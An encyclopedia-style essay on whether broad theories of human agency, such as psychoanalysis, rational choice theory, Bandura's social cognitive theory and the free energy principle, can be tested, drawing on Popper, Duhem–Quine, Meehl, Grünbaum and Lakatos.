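# Testability and falsifiability of broad theories of human agency

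## What broad theories of agency claim and why they are hard to test

Agency is the capacity to act. A theory of agency is an attempt to distinguish actions, such as raising an arm, from things that merely happen to a person, such as an arm jerking in a spasm, and often also to explain why people act as they do. Some of these theories are very broad and are meant to cover all human conduct, from choosing a career to buying a sandwich. Critics have long objected that such a theory will fit anything a person does, so no evidence could count against it. The objection is sometimes right, but it combines several complaints, and judging it requires some vocabulary and an understanding of how people derive predictions from theories.

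### The standard account of action

Most philosophers of action start from work that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson published in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard conception that came out of this work holds that the notion of action derives from that of intentional action, and that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. If a student studies for an exam with her lamp on and so keeps her roommate awake, Anscombe and Davidson would count one event, which is intentional as studying and unintentional as keeping the roommate awake. They count it as her action because it is intentional under at least one description.

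Davidson's work also laid the groundwork for a causal theory, on which an event is an intentional action, done for a reason, if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states make the action sensible from the agent's own point of view, and are typically a desire and a belief. A student who studies, for example, wants to pass and believes that studying will help. Many philosophers now add intentions, which they no longer think reducible to desires and beliefs. The theory requires that the states cause the event "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. His intention to loosen his grip unnerves him so much that his hand slips. The intention caused the movement, but the climber did not let go of the rope intentionally. How to define "the right way" remains the theory's most persistent problem.

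Broad theories of agency make two kinds of claim. The first defines an action as an event with the right mental causes, so an event without them would not count as an action and could not be a counterexample. The second is that beliefs and desires cause much of what people do, and experiments could provide evidence for or against it.

The standard theory has several rivals. Non-causal theorists hold that giving a reason for an action reveals the agent's goal without naming a cause. Agent-causal theorists hold that the cause is the agent herself, a lasting substance, and not any event or state in her. Volitionists trace action to uncaused acts of will. Dual-standpoint theorists, whose view arguably goes back to Kant, think that agency makes sense only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do, and that no theoretical account of it is possible. Harry Frankfurt argued that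 persons are special because they have desires about which of their own desires should move them, though this may be more an extension of the standard theory than a competitor. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a "minimal agency" that needs no mental representations, and which a bacterium has because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself going.

### Four frameworks

Philosophers' accounts of action are little help in predicting what a particular person will do. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have built broad theories that aim to predict more, and the debate about testability is mostly about four of them.

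Psychoanalysis, developed by Sigmund Freud and his successors, explains behaviour at least partly by unconscious desires and motives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, Freud held that an unconscious id drives people to satisfy instinctive desires, while a self-interested ego and a moral superego may redirect or overrule the id.

Rational choice theory, which is widely used in economics, treats people as choosing whatever best serves their preferences given what they expect to happen. According to *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004), economists typically assume that people with only partial information assign probabilities to what they do not know and maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

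Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory holds that people plan, regulate and examine their own conduct. Bandura (2007) writes in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* that to be an agent is "to influence intentionally one's functioning and life circumstances". The theory's central mechanism is self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can produce the effects they want by acting.

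The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, which Gershman (2019) summarises in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* as the claim that the brain seeks to minimise surprise. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) present it more broadly as a mathematical description of what anything must do to exist as a distinct thing.

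### From framework to prediction

All four are frameworks, that is, sets of general concepts and principles from which people can build many specific theories. Psychologists often move straight from a framework to an experiment, and Guest and Martin (2021), in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, argue that this skips the steps that give a result its meaning. Their own scheme has six levels, from framework down to data. Treating a model's written specification and its computer code as one level, and leaving the data themselves aside, gives four. Here is the student again, as a rational choice theorist might describe her:

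1. Framework: people do what they expect to bring them the most of what they value.
2. Process theory, an account of how a particular system carries out the framework's principles, with consequences that someone could observe: each evening the student compares what studying would add to her chance of passing with what the evening would cost her.
3. Model: write *V* for what passing is worth to her, *g* for the amount by which she thinks an evening's study raises her chance of passing, and *C* for the cost of the evening. She studies if *g* × *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose passing is worth $200 to her, an evening adds 0.30 to her chance, and she would give up a shift that pays $40. Then 0.30 × 200 is 60, which is more than 40.
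4. Single prediction: she will study tonight.

Only predictions can be compared directly with evidence. Guest and Martin illustrate this with ACT-R, a general architecture for building models of human thought. ACT-R cannot be tested against data as it stands. Researchers must first build a specific theory within it, then a model, then a hypothesis, and even then ACT-R itself is perhaps "in some sense unfalsifiable". The free energy principle has a similar structure. Its associated process theory is active inference, according to which agents act to keep expected surprise and uncertainty low. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) treats active inference as falsifiable but cites Friston's remark that the principle itself is a mathematical construct.

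A small change in Bandura's theory shows how difficult a framework can be to test by experiment. In 2007 he listed four core properties of agency: intentionality, forethought, self-reactiveness (holding oneself to standards) and self-reflectiveness. *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2017) lists three, and moves the making of action plans from intentionality to forethought. It is hard to think of an observation that could have decided between the two lists. Either list may still be useful for the process theories that people derive from it.

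### Falsifiable, testable, ad hoc

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "She will study tonight" is falsifiable because she might be observed not studying. "She will do whatever she most wants to do" is falsifiable only if someone specifies beforehand what she wants. A falsifiable statement can still be true, since it is falsified only when someone makes the contradicting observation. "Testable" is a looser term for claims that obtainable evidence would count for or against, even if not conclusively. For example, one student who cares about grades but rarely studies would not contradict the claim that students who care more about grades tend to study more, but a good survey would provide evidence for or against it.

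Accommodation means fitting a theory to a result already known, rather than predicting it. This is acceptable in itself. Einstein's general theory of relativity accommodated an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Accommodation becomes a problem when people present it as prediction. Guest and Martin call it scientific dishonesty when researchers replace a hypothesis their data contradicted with one that fits, without going back to the theory to ask what has to change.

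A change to a theory is ad hoc if it saves the theory from a failed prediction but yields no new testable consequence. For example, if the student goes to the cinema, contrary to the theory's prediction, the theorist might reply that she was in an odd mood. That reply is ad hoc if the trip is the only possible evidence of the mood.

### The Duhem–Quine point

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that a failed prediction does not show that the theory behind it is false. A hypothesis by itself has no observable consequences. Physicists can derive a prediction from it only by adding auxiliary assumptions about how the instruments work, what else is acting on the object, and which background theories hold. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should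 be changed", as Duhem wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

Duhem's own example was light. The accepted version of the particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, but Foucault's experiment showed that it travels slower. Most people thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted, as a whole, the group of propositions from which Newton and his followers derived the speeds, and that with enough effort physicists could have built a different optics that still assumed particles.

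Two cases from astronomy show why this matters in practice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside it. Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Neither proposal was ad hoc, since astronomers could look for both planets. But they could not have told from the failed predictions alone that the first problem lay in their assumption about the planets and the second in the theory.

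W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He pictured beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, and held that a person can keep any belief by making large enough changes elsewhere in the web. But he thought many of these rescues ridiculous, and held that people sensibly prefer to change as little as they can. Larry Laudan has argued that those who draw sweeping conclusions about the irrationality of science slide from the weak claim that a belief can always be rescued to the far stronger claim that every rescue is equally reasonable.

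Broad theories of agency are often hard to test because their predictions also depend on other assumptions. Gershman shows this for predictive coding, the proposal that higher regions of the brain send predictions down while lower regions send errors up. Friston and his co-workers derived predictive coding from the free energy principle together with assumptions about how the brain's internal model is organised, two simplifications in how the brain represents and computes probabilities, and a particular method of optimisation, though it is often treated as following from the principle alone. If an experiment gave evidence against predictive coding, the fault could lie with the principle or with any of these additions.

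### Why beliefs and goals make it worse

Suppose the model predicted that the student would study tonight, but she works her shift instead. The rational choice theorist can repair the model in at least two ways. Perhaps she cares less about the exam than he thought, and passing is worth only $100 to her. Studying is then worth 0.30 × $100 = $30, less than the $40 she earns at work. Or perhaps he was right about her goals but wrong about her beliefs. If she thinks she already knows the material, so that an evening of study would add only 0.15 to her chance of passing, studying is worth 0.15 × $200, which is also $30. Countless other repairs would also fit what she did, because her choice depends on the product of the two numbers, and a lower value for one can make up for a higher value of the other. The encyclopedia entry on underdetermination gives a similar example. If we know only that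 someone spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, we can rule out six oranges but can't tell how many of each they bought.

Explanations of action are harder to test than the explanation of Uranus's orbit. Astronomers could look for Neptune with a telescope, but nobody can see a belief or a desire that way, and the usual evidence for both is the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The standard account adds to the difficulty because it explains an action by finding a belief and a desire that make the action sensible. An interpreter can nearly always find such a pair, especially if he may add goals freely, such as that she wanted to fail to spite her parents.

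More observations of her choices help only if the two repairs predict different choices. If the value of passing doubles, say because the exam counts for twice as much, both repairs predict that she studies, because 0.30 × 200 and 0.15 × 400 are both 60. A $50 prize for passing would distinguish them. If passing was worth $100 to her, it is now worth $150, and 0.30 × 150 is 45, so she studies. If it was worth $200, it is now worth $250, and 0.15 × 250 is 37.50, so she goes to work. But this test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the prize adds to what passing is worth to her and doesn't change how prepared she thinks she is.

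Another remedy is to ask people what they expect. Manski recommends that economists measure expectations directly, as subjective probabilities, because observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. If the student reports that an evening of study would raise her chance of passing by 0.30, then her going to work implies that passing is worth less than about $133 to her. If she would also pay $150 for a guaranteed pass, some part of the model must be wrong. The reported probability thus makes it possible to test a model that would otherwise fit either choice.

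It does not remove the Duhem–Quine point, since the theorist now relies on her report. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people appeared to give reasons that could not have been the ones they acted on. Critics have found serious faults in the methods, and Nisbett and Wilson held that people often name the real causes of what they do. Still, a report is only evidence about a belief, and philosophers disagree about what it is evidence of. Realists say that the student has inner states with a definite content, which better methods might pin down. On Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist stance, we can appropriately ascribe beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict behaviour. On this view, if two ascriptions predict equally well, there may be no further fact to find.

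### Four views of the standard

People disagree about what to require of a broad theory of agency. One view, which descends from Karl Popper, is that an empirical theory must rule out some behaviour that people could conceivably show. Another, which owes most to Imre Lakatos, is that a framework should be judged by the research it produces over the years, and above all by whether its defenders' revisions lead to new predictions that succeed. A third view is that the core of a theory of agency is a definition of action or a piece of mathematics, which no observation could refute, and that only the process theories people build on it can be tested. A fourth is that testability comes in degrees, which researchers can measure by how much conceivable behaviour a theory excludes and how likely a given test would be to expose the theory if it were false.

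## The view that a theory of agency must rule out some behaviour

Theories of human conduct led Karl Popper to this view in Vienna in the winter of 1919–20. Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled that friends who admired Marx, Freud or Alfred Adler found confirmations of these thinkers' theories wherever they looked. Adler traced much of what people do to feelings of inferiority. Popper, who helped with Adler's social work among children in the city's working-class districts, once told him about a case that did not seem to fit. Adler explained it by inferiority feelings without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

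Einstein's theory of gravitation seemed quite different to Popper. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars close to the sun in the sky should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, as Arthur Eddington's expedition did in 1919, and photographs showing no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper generalised from this contrast that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it can conflict with some conceivable observation. He also held that a confirmation counts in a theory's favour only if the prediction was risky, meaning that someone who did not know the theory would have expected something else.

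### The drowning child

Popper based his case against Freud and Adler on two imaginary men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex, and that the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards something admirable. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Either theory could explain every human behaviour Popper could think of. Admirers saw this as the best argument for the theories, but Popper came to see it as their weakness.

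The example proves less than it seems to, because a theory can explain opposite outcomes and still be testable. Newton's mechanics explains both why a planet stays in orbit and why a comet leaves the solar system, but astronomers can measure each body's speed and position first and then work out which it will do. The Freudian's explanations would be testable in the same way if he could establish beforehand which man had repressed his wishes and which had sublimated them. Instead, he infers the repression from the drowning and the sublimation from the rescue, so neither explanation is evidence for his theory.

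Popper similarly argued in a footnote that observations support a theory only if people agree beforehand which results would refute it. He doubted that analysts had ever discussed what response from a patient would refute psychoanalysis itself, as opposed to one diagnosis. He thought concepts such as ambivalence made agreement harder, since an analyst can interpret hatred as hidden love, or the reverse. Patients may also pick up what their analyst expects and supply it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy helped cause the events it foretold. This effect is a hazard for any theory of agency, because people can hear of a theory that describes them and change what they do.

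Popper thought the theories he disliked failed in different ways. Some of Marx's predictions about the coming revolution were testable, and in Popper's view events had falsified them. Marx's followers then made the theory untestable by reinterpreting both it and the evidence until the two agreed. Popper thought Freud's and Adler's theories had never been testable.

An unfalsifiable theory can still be meaningful and true. Popper meant his criterion only to separate the statements of empirical science from all others, and he used it to criticise Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus* treated everything outside natural science as nonsense. "At least one person has at some time acted without any motive" is clear and may well be true, but no observation could contradict it. Popper believed that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that their ideas might one day find a place in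 a testable psychology. He wrote that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths. Newton's theory of the tides, for example, descended from the astrologers' belief that the heavenly bodies influence events on earth. Galileo had rejected the idea that the moon causes the tides, partly, Popper supposed, because it sounded like astrology.

### Forbidding more and forbidding less

Some theories are more falsifiable than others. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper compared the claim that planets move in circles with the claim that they move in ellipses. A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so any observation that would refute the ellipse claim would also refute the circle claim, and many others would refute only the circle claim. The circle claim is therefore more informative, but it is also less likely to be true because it can be wrong in more ways. Popper concluded that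 scientists who want informative theories can't also be looking for the most probable ones. Later researchers have tried to measure how much a theory forbids, but this comparison needs no numbers because the circle claim forbids everything the ellipse claim does and more.

Theories of agency can be ranked by how much behaviour they rule out. "People always try to make as much money as they can" rules out a great deal, including anonymous gifts to charity. "People always pursue their own interests" rules out less, and how much less depends on what counts as an interest. "People always pursue some goal" rules out hardly anything unless someone specifies how to identify the goal. People do give anonymously, so the first claim is false, and a defender will be tempted to fall back on the second and then the third, which are harder to refute because they rule out less. So when a very broad theory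 of agency has survived for decades, its survival is weak evidence for it unless its holders can point to conduct that would have counted against it.

Popper's criterion requires only that a refuting observation be conceivable. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also practised psychoanalytic therapy, asked for more. In a series of papers from 1967 onwards, he complained that his colleagues' theories faced tests that were far too easy. A typical theory in psychology predicts only a direction, for instance that students with more confidence in their abilities study more than students with less. But nearly everything in psychology is at least slightly correlated with nearly everything else, so in a large enough sample the two groups will differ one way or the other, and a worthless theory will predict the right direction about half the time. Meehl found it paradoxical that better instruments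 and bigger samples make a physicist's theory harder to confirm but a psychologist's theory easier. In physics they expose small errors in a predicted number, while in psychology they make trivial differences statistically significant.

He wanted theories to predict a number, or at least a range that is narrow compared with what people would expect without the theory. Suppose that, without the theory, confident students seem equally likely to study any amount from five hours a week less than other students to five hours more. A theory that predicts two to two and a half hours more covers half an hour of that ten-hour range, so it would be right by luck one time in twenty. Theories of agency rarely yield numbers, so this demand is hard for them to meet. When one does, as when a rational choice theorist assigns a value to passing an exam, the number usually comes from the particular model and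 not from the framework.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, but she doesn't require the prediction to take any particular form. The result must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. Suppose a researcher asked a thousand people whether they acted yesterday on what they most wanted, all things considered, and nearly all said yes. Their answers would agree with the claim that people always act on their strongest desire. But the test would not be severe, because many people work out what they most wanted from what they did, so they would probably say yes even if the claim were false. Mayo also disagrees with Popper, who refused to treat a theory that had survived testing as more likely to be true or more reliable.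 She thinks that passing a severe test gives positive grounds for accepting the particular claim, though not automatically for accepting the broader theory from which someone derived it.

### Did Freud make claims that could fail?

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, thought that Popper had got Freud wrong, and had taken his own failure to imagine a contrary case as proof that none was possible. Grünbaum's favourite counterexample was Freud's theory that paranoid delusions require repressed homosexuality. Freud believed that a man who cannot admit he loves another man turns the love into hatred, then projects the hatred onto the other man and comes to see him as his persecutor.

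Freud's theory that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia rules out some observations. In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering Thomas Nagel's May 1994 review there, Grünbaum listed two findings that he took to refute the theory. Some openly practising homosexuals are paranoid, though they are not repressing their homosexuality. And some paranoid people feel persecuted by someone of the opposite sex, without any earlier persecutor of their own sex. He had also proposed a test that can be done outside psychoanalytic treatment. If taboos cause the repression and the repression causes the paranoia, then paranoia should become rarer as a society grows more tolerant of homosexuality.

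In 1915 Freud published a case whose title said that it ran counter to the psychoanalytic theory of paranoia. The patient was a woman who believed that a man was persecuting her, whereas the theory required a persecutor of the same sex. After a second interview, Freud concluded that her original persecutor had been an older woman at her workplace, so the case fitted the theory after all. Grünbaum could cite the title as evidence that Freud knew what a contrary case would look like, while a Popperian could cite the second interview as evidence that Freud rescued his theory from one. Which reading is right depends on whether Freud would have found such a woman in any patient's life if he had looked for one, and a single case cannot settle that.

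Grünbaum thought the real problem was the evidence. Freud based his account of repression on the claim that people tend to forget what is disagreeable. Showing that unpleasantness causes forgetting would require comparing how often people forget painful experiences with how often they forget others. Freud offered no such comparison, and he had to acknowledge that he vividly remembered being humiliated by his father as a child. Grünbaum also suspected that analysts suggest to patients much of what they then report. In an interview with Simply Charly, he added that falsifiability is far too weak a test of science, because "the moon is made of green cheese" would pass it.

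Later research on paranoia shows why a falsifiable claim may still lack good evidence. *Homosexuality and Paranoid Schizophrenia*, a survey of 150 cases and a control group, reported strong support for three consequences of Freud's theory. It also acknowledged that the two traits might occur together by coincidence, and it had no delusions in the control group to compare with the patients'. This is weak support under Mayo's condition, because the survey might well have had the same results if Freud had been wrong about the cause, for instance if something else made both traits common among the patients studied.

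Two replies to Grünbaum limit what the paranoia example can show. Sass (1998) grants that the claim about paranoia may yield refutable predictions, but says that many of Freud's other claims clearly do not. Nagel, replying in The New York Review of Books, finds the claim implausible on its face and is happy to give it up, because he thinks Freud's achievement was a way of understanding people that extends ordinary psychological explanation to irrational conduct. On this view, psychoanalysis is supported by the countless everyday cases in which we successfully explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires.

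Nagel's defence works only if the support for everyday psychological explanations carries over to Freud's extension of them. We can all check that insults make people angry, but that tells us little about whether a man forgot a Latin word because he feared his mistress was pregnant, one of Freud's own examples. Nagel would have us ask whether such an explanation is intuitively credible and better than the alternatives. Grünbaum replied that analysts' intuitions conflict. The followers of Heinz Kohut, for example, reject Freud's view that repressed wishes cause neurosis and blame failures in the patient's early environment. Both schools can make sense of the same patient, and Nagel offers no way to choose between them except by trusting one school's intuitions over the other's. So Popper was wrong that Freud never made testable claims, but his complaint does apply to psychoanalysis as Nagel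 defends it.

### The principle that Popper exempted

Popper's own account of social science contains a broad theory of agency, and he advised researchers not to blame it when their predictions fail. In *The Rationality Principle (1967)* he argued that social scientists explain events by building models of typical situations. A model of a man hurrying across a busy road might include the traffic, the signals, the rules of the road, what he knows about them, and his aim of getting across quickly and safely. To explain his movements, the model also needs an assumption about what people do in such situations. Similarly, a lamp and two wooden balls can represent the sun, earth and moon, but an astronomer needs Newton's laws to explain how they move. In the social sciences, the assumption is the rationality principle, which states that people act appropriately to their situation as they see it.

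Popper called the principle that people act appropriately to their situation almost empty, and also false. A flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space violates it, and one such case is enough to refute a universal claim. Yet Popper advised researchers to keep the principle when a social theory fails a test and to blame the model of the situation instead. He gave several reasons. Researchers already know that the principle isn't strictly true, so they would learn little by blaming it. A model is more informative and easier to test. The principle is close enough to the truth that when a theory fails badly, most of the fault will normally lie in the model. Tests usually compare two models that both rely on the principle, so they give no reason to reject it. Without it, researchers would have nothing to stop them from building models arbitrarily.

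This looks like the manoeuvre that Popper condemned in Marx's followers, and his example of the drowning child makes the problem worse. One man pushed the child in because he wanted it dead, and another jumped in because he wanted to save it. Each did something suited to his aim, so the rationality principle explains both men as easily as Freud's or Adler's theory did. Popper even interpreted Freud's account of neurosis as an application of his own scheme. On his reading, a child becomes neurotic because that is the best way out it can see from a situation too hard for it to understand, which makes becoming neurotic a rational act.

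The driver is a less decisive counterexample than Popper supposed, because Popper used two versions of the principle without distinguishing them. If people must act appropriately to the situation as it really is, the driver refutes the principle, but so does anyone who makes a sensible decision on false information. If they need only act appropriately to the situation as they see it, an interpreter can protect the principle by saying that the driver thought a space might open up or wanted to let off steam. Frederick (2013), in *Popper, Rationality and The Possibility of Social Science*, noticed the slip and argues that the driver would admit, if he stopped to think, that he was not serving his aims. That makes even the second version falsifiable in principle, provided we trust the driver's account of his aims over an ingenious interpreter's.

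Frederick also gives the best defence of Popper's advice. He reads the rationality principle as a rule for research, under which social scientists should keep looking for the aims and information that would explain what someone did. If an economist's model fails and he declares the people who contradicted it irrational, any behaviour the model doesn't fit falls outside its scope. Blaming the rationality principle is therefore the ad hoc move, while keeping it forces him to produce a better model, which can also fail. When the student goes to work instead of studying, Popper would have the theorist revise the goals or beliefs he ascribed to her rather than call her irrational.

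Read this way, the advice is consistent with Popper's criterion only if the new model has consequences of its own that someone can check, a condition Popper left too vague. If the theorist decides that the student values passing less than he thought, he can check by offering her the $50 prize. If he only adjusts the value to fit each choice after she makes it, he technically follows Popper's advice but does what Popper accused the Freudians of doing. Even when the condition is met, the advice has a drawback, because no failed prediction will ever lead a researcher who follows it to give up the principle. Popper in effect allowed social scientists to protect one central assumption from refutation, which is close to what Lakatos later recommended for science in general.

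Frederick thinks the principle needs to be revised as well as defended. It predicts a specific action only if the agent sees just one suitable option. If someone is choosing between two equally good plumbers who quote the same price, the principle can rule out her hiring a worse, more expensive one, but it doesn't predict which of the two she will hire. A deeper problem comes from Popper's own belief that people can question anything they think. Kepler thought a telescope was impossible, but Galileo built one. Since a rational person may always test her own view of the situation by acting against it, the principle seems to rule out no behaviour at all.

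He therefore restates it in terms of probability. If someone sees only one suitable option and does not question that view, the probability that she will try to take it is close to 1. If she knows she might be mistaken, the probability is perhaps a little lower but still close to 1. This is enough for most social science, since demand falls when a price rises even if a few buyers buy as much as before. To explain a single historical event, Frederick would treat "close to 1" as 1 and count the explanation as refuted if the person did something else. A historian may save the explanation by saying the person acted irrationally, but only if independent evidence shows that she did.

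This last rule contributes most to making the principle testable, because it blocks the easy excuse while allowing that people are sometimes irrational. The probabilities contribute less. If "close to 1" meant at least 0.95, and 40 people in 100 ignored the only option they thought suitable, that would count heavily against the principle. Frederick doubts that research could ever supply such numbers and thinks that social scientists can probably manage without them. Meehl would not have been satisfied with this, because without a number nobody can say how many exceptions would be too many.

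### Chosen or determined

Sociologists also disagree about theories of agency that seem to rule out no behaviour. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), Talcott Parsons proposed a "voluntaristic" theory in which people choose means to their ends under the guidance of norms and are not simply driven by circumstances. Anthony Giddens later made the power to do otherwise part of the definition of agency. *Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* quotes his description of an agent as someone who "could, at any phase in a given sequence of conduct, have acted differently". Both wanted to leave room for choice in a discipline that explains much of what people do by class, institutions and upbringing.

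Steven Loyal and Barry Barnes replied in *"Agency" as a Red Herring in Social Theory* (2001) that no evidence available to sociologists can distinguish actions that people chose from actions that something determined. If a student from a family of doctors goes to medical school, one sociologist can say that she chose to and another that her background made her. Even if everyone expected her to go, she may have chosen freely, since free people can be predictable. If she then drops out to become a potter, a cause that nobody has identified may have determined that too. To settle the matter, someone would have to put her back in exactly the same position, with the same history and thoughts, and see whether she ever acted differently. Loyal and Barnes conclude that the contrast explains nothing in sociology, though people use it in ordinary life to hold each other responsible.

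Whether Loyal and Barnes's argument succeeds depends on what "could have acted differently" means. *Free will, determinism and the “problem” of structure and agency* distinguishes two readings, as philosophers have long done. On the categorical reading, the student could have acted differently even if everything up to that moment, including her beliefs and desires, had been the same. On the counterfactual reading, she would have acted differently if her beliefs or desires had been different. The argument is strong against the categorical reading, since nobody can rerun the moment. It fails against the counterfactual reading, because researchers can change what people believe or what they stand to gain and see whether they act differently, for example by offering half of a group of students a prize for passing.

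Historians can find evidence of this kind too. The roughly 500 ordinary German men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot some 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland in 1942 and 1943 and sent another 45,000 to the death camp at Treblinka. Christopher Browning reports in his history of the battalion that before the first massacre, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and he gave them other duties. No document can show whether any of the others could have stepped forward with exactly the same thoughts in his head. But the offer and the treatment of those who accepted it are strong evidence that a man who wanted to refuse that day could have done so, and they count heavily against the claim that the men took part because they would have been killed for refusing.

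The argument therefore does not affect most theories of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard conception of action is not committed to any particular account of what acting intentionally and for reasons involves. Nor does that conception require the categorical power to do otherwise, and Harry Frankfurt argued that people can act freely and responsibly even when they could not have done anything else. The argument also does not affect Bandura's claim that people's confidence in their abilities affects what they do, because the truth of that claim does not depend on whether every action has a sufficient cause. Loyal and Barnes have a case against theories that explain what people do partly by an uncaused choice, or by the agent herself as an uncaused cause. But their argument does not refute these theories, since it shows only that sociologists have no evidence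 for or against them. By Popper's standards, such theories could still be meaningful and even true, but they have no place in an empirical sociology.

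## The view that frameworks are judged by the research they produce

Popper advised social scientists to keep the rationality principle when a prediction fails and to revise their model of the situation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave similar advice for all of science. Scientists rarely abandon a major theory because of one failed prediction, and Lakatos thought they were usually right not to. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, his view was partly an attempt to combine Popper's falsificationism with Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientific theories change.

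### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos judged research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a set of principles that its researchers have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, researchers change the protective belt, which consists of auxiliary assumptions such as how many planets there are or how the atmosphere bends light.

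A programme also includes a rough plan for what to work on next, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. Newton, for example, first worked out the orbit of a single point-like planet around a fixed sun. Then he let the sun move, added more planets and gave them all a size. He knew the early models were false, so he replaced them without waiting for a prediction to fail.

Because a programme's defenders decide to protect its hard core from refutation, Lakatos judged the programme by how they change its protective belt. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts some fact that the old one did not, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if the changes only account for facts that people already know. Lakatos liked to contrast Newton's programme with Marx's. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the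 comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and an astronomer saw it on Christmas night that year. Marxists expected the first socialist revolution to happen in an advanced industrial country and workers to become poorer. They explained only afterwards why the revolution had happened in Russia and why many workers had become richer.

Suppose again that the student goes to work when the rational choice theorist expected her to study. He keeps his general principle and decides that she thinks she already knows the material. This change is theoretically progressive if he also predicts that she will keep going to work until she gets a bad mark in a practice test, and will then go back to her books. It is empirically progressive if that prediction comes true. But if she gets the bad mark and goes to work anyway, he may say that she blames the teacher, and next week that she has stopped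 caring about the exam. Each explanation may be plausible, but if none of them ever lets him predict what she will do, his programme is degenerating.

Lakatos first took new facts to be ones that nobody had yet observed, but this is too strict for theories of agency, because people have been observing each other for thousands of years. His colleague Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is new for a theory if nobody used it in building the theory. By this definition, Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory about as well as a prediction would, because Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it. Lakatos accepted the proposal, which makes the standard fairer but requires knowing how someone arrived at a theory. That is hard to find out for theories of agency, because the theorist already knows how people behave.

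### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected in 1970 that this standard never gives grounds for rejecting a programme unless it comes with a time limit. A programme that has lagged behind the facts for twenty years may start predicting new ones the following year. If it was reasonable to wait twenty years, it is hard to say why waiting one more would not be. Yet any fixed limit would be arbitrary, and might have led researchers to abandon programmes that later succeeded.

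In one of Lakatos's own examples, the wait lasted about a century. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists then measured chlorine at about 35.5, and better measurements did not bring the figure closer to a whole number. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, with little success. Around 1920 Francis Aston showed that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's followers had been right that the samples were mixtures, though chemical purification could not have shown it.

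Lakatos replied that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as she admits how badly it has done and how risky her choice is. He set no limit, but added that journals could reject her papers and foundations could refuse to fund her. Feyerabend answered that a standard which allows scientists to do anything they like is not a standard. The two planned to publish their dispute as a book, *For and Against Method*, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, Lakatos's death in 1974 ended the plan.

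Lakatos was right that a programme's record can be informative without showing when to abandon it. Knowing that a horse has lost its last ten races is useful to a bettor, even without a rule for how many losses should make her stop betting on it. But his remark about journals and foundations raises Feyerabend's problem again. An editor or funder has to decide when to stop supporting a programme, and a programme without money is much less likely to recover, so the decision may cause the failure that seems to justify it. Comparing the programme with its rivals makes the decision less arbitrary. Lakatos's choice between programmes depends on their relative progress, as PhilPapers' *Research Programs* notes, so a slow programme with no competitor may still be the best one available.

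### Is it well supported?

Larry Laudan wanted to drop the question of what makes something scientific. In a 1983 essay he argued that philosophers had failed for more than two thousand years to find a criterion that separates science from everything else. Like Grünbaum, he complained that Popper's criterion counts plainly false claims as scientific, such as the claim that the earth is flat. Laudan thought people should ask how good the evidence is for each claim.

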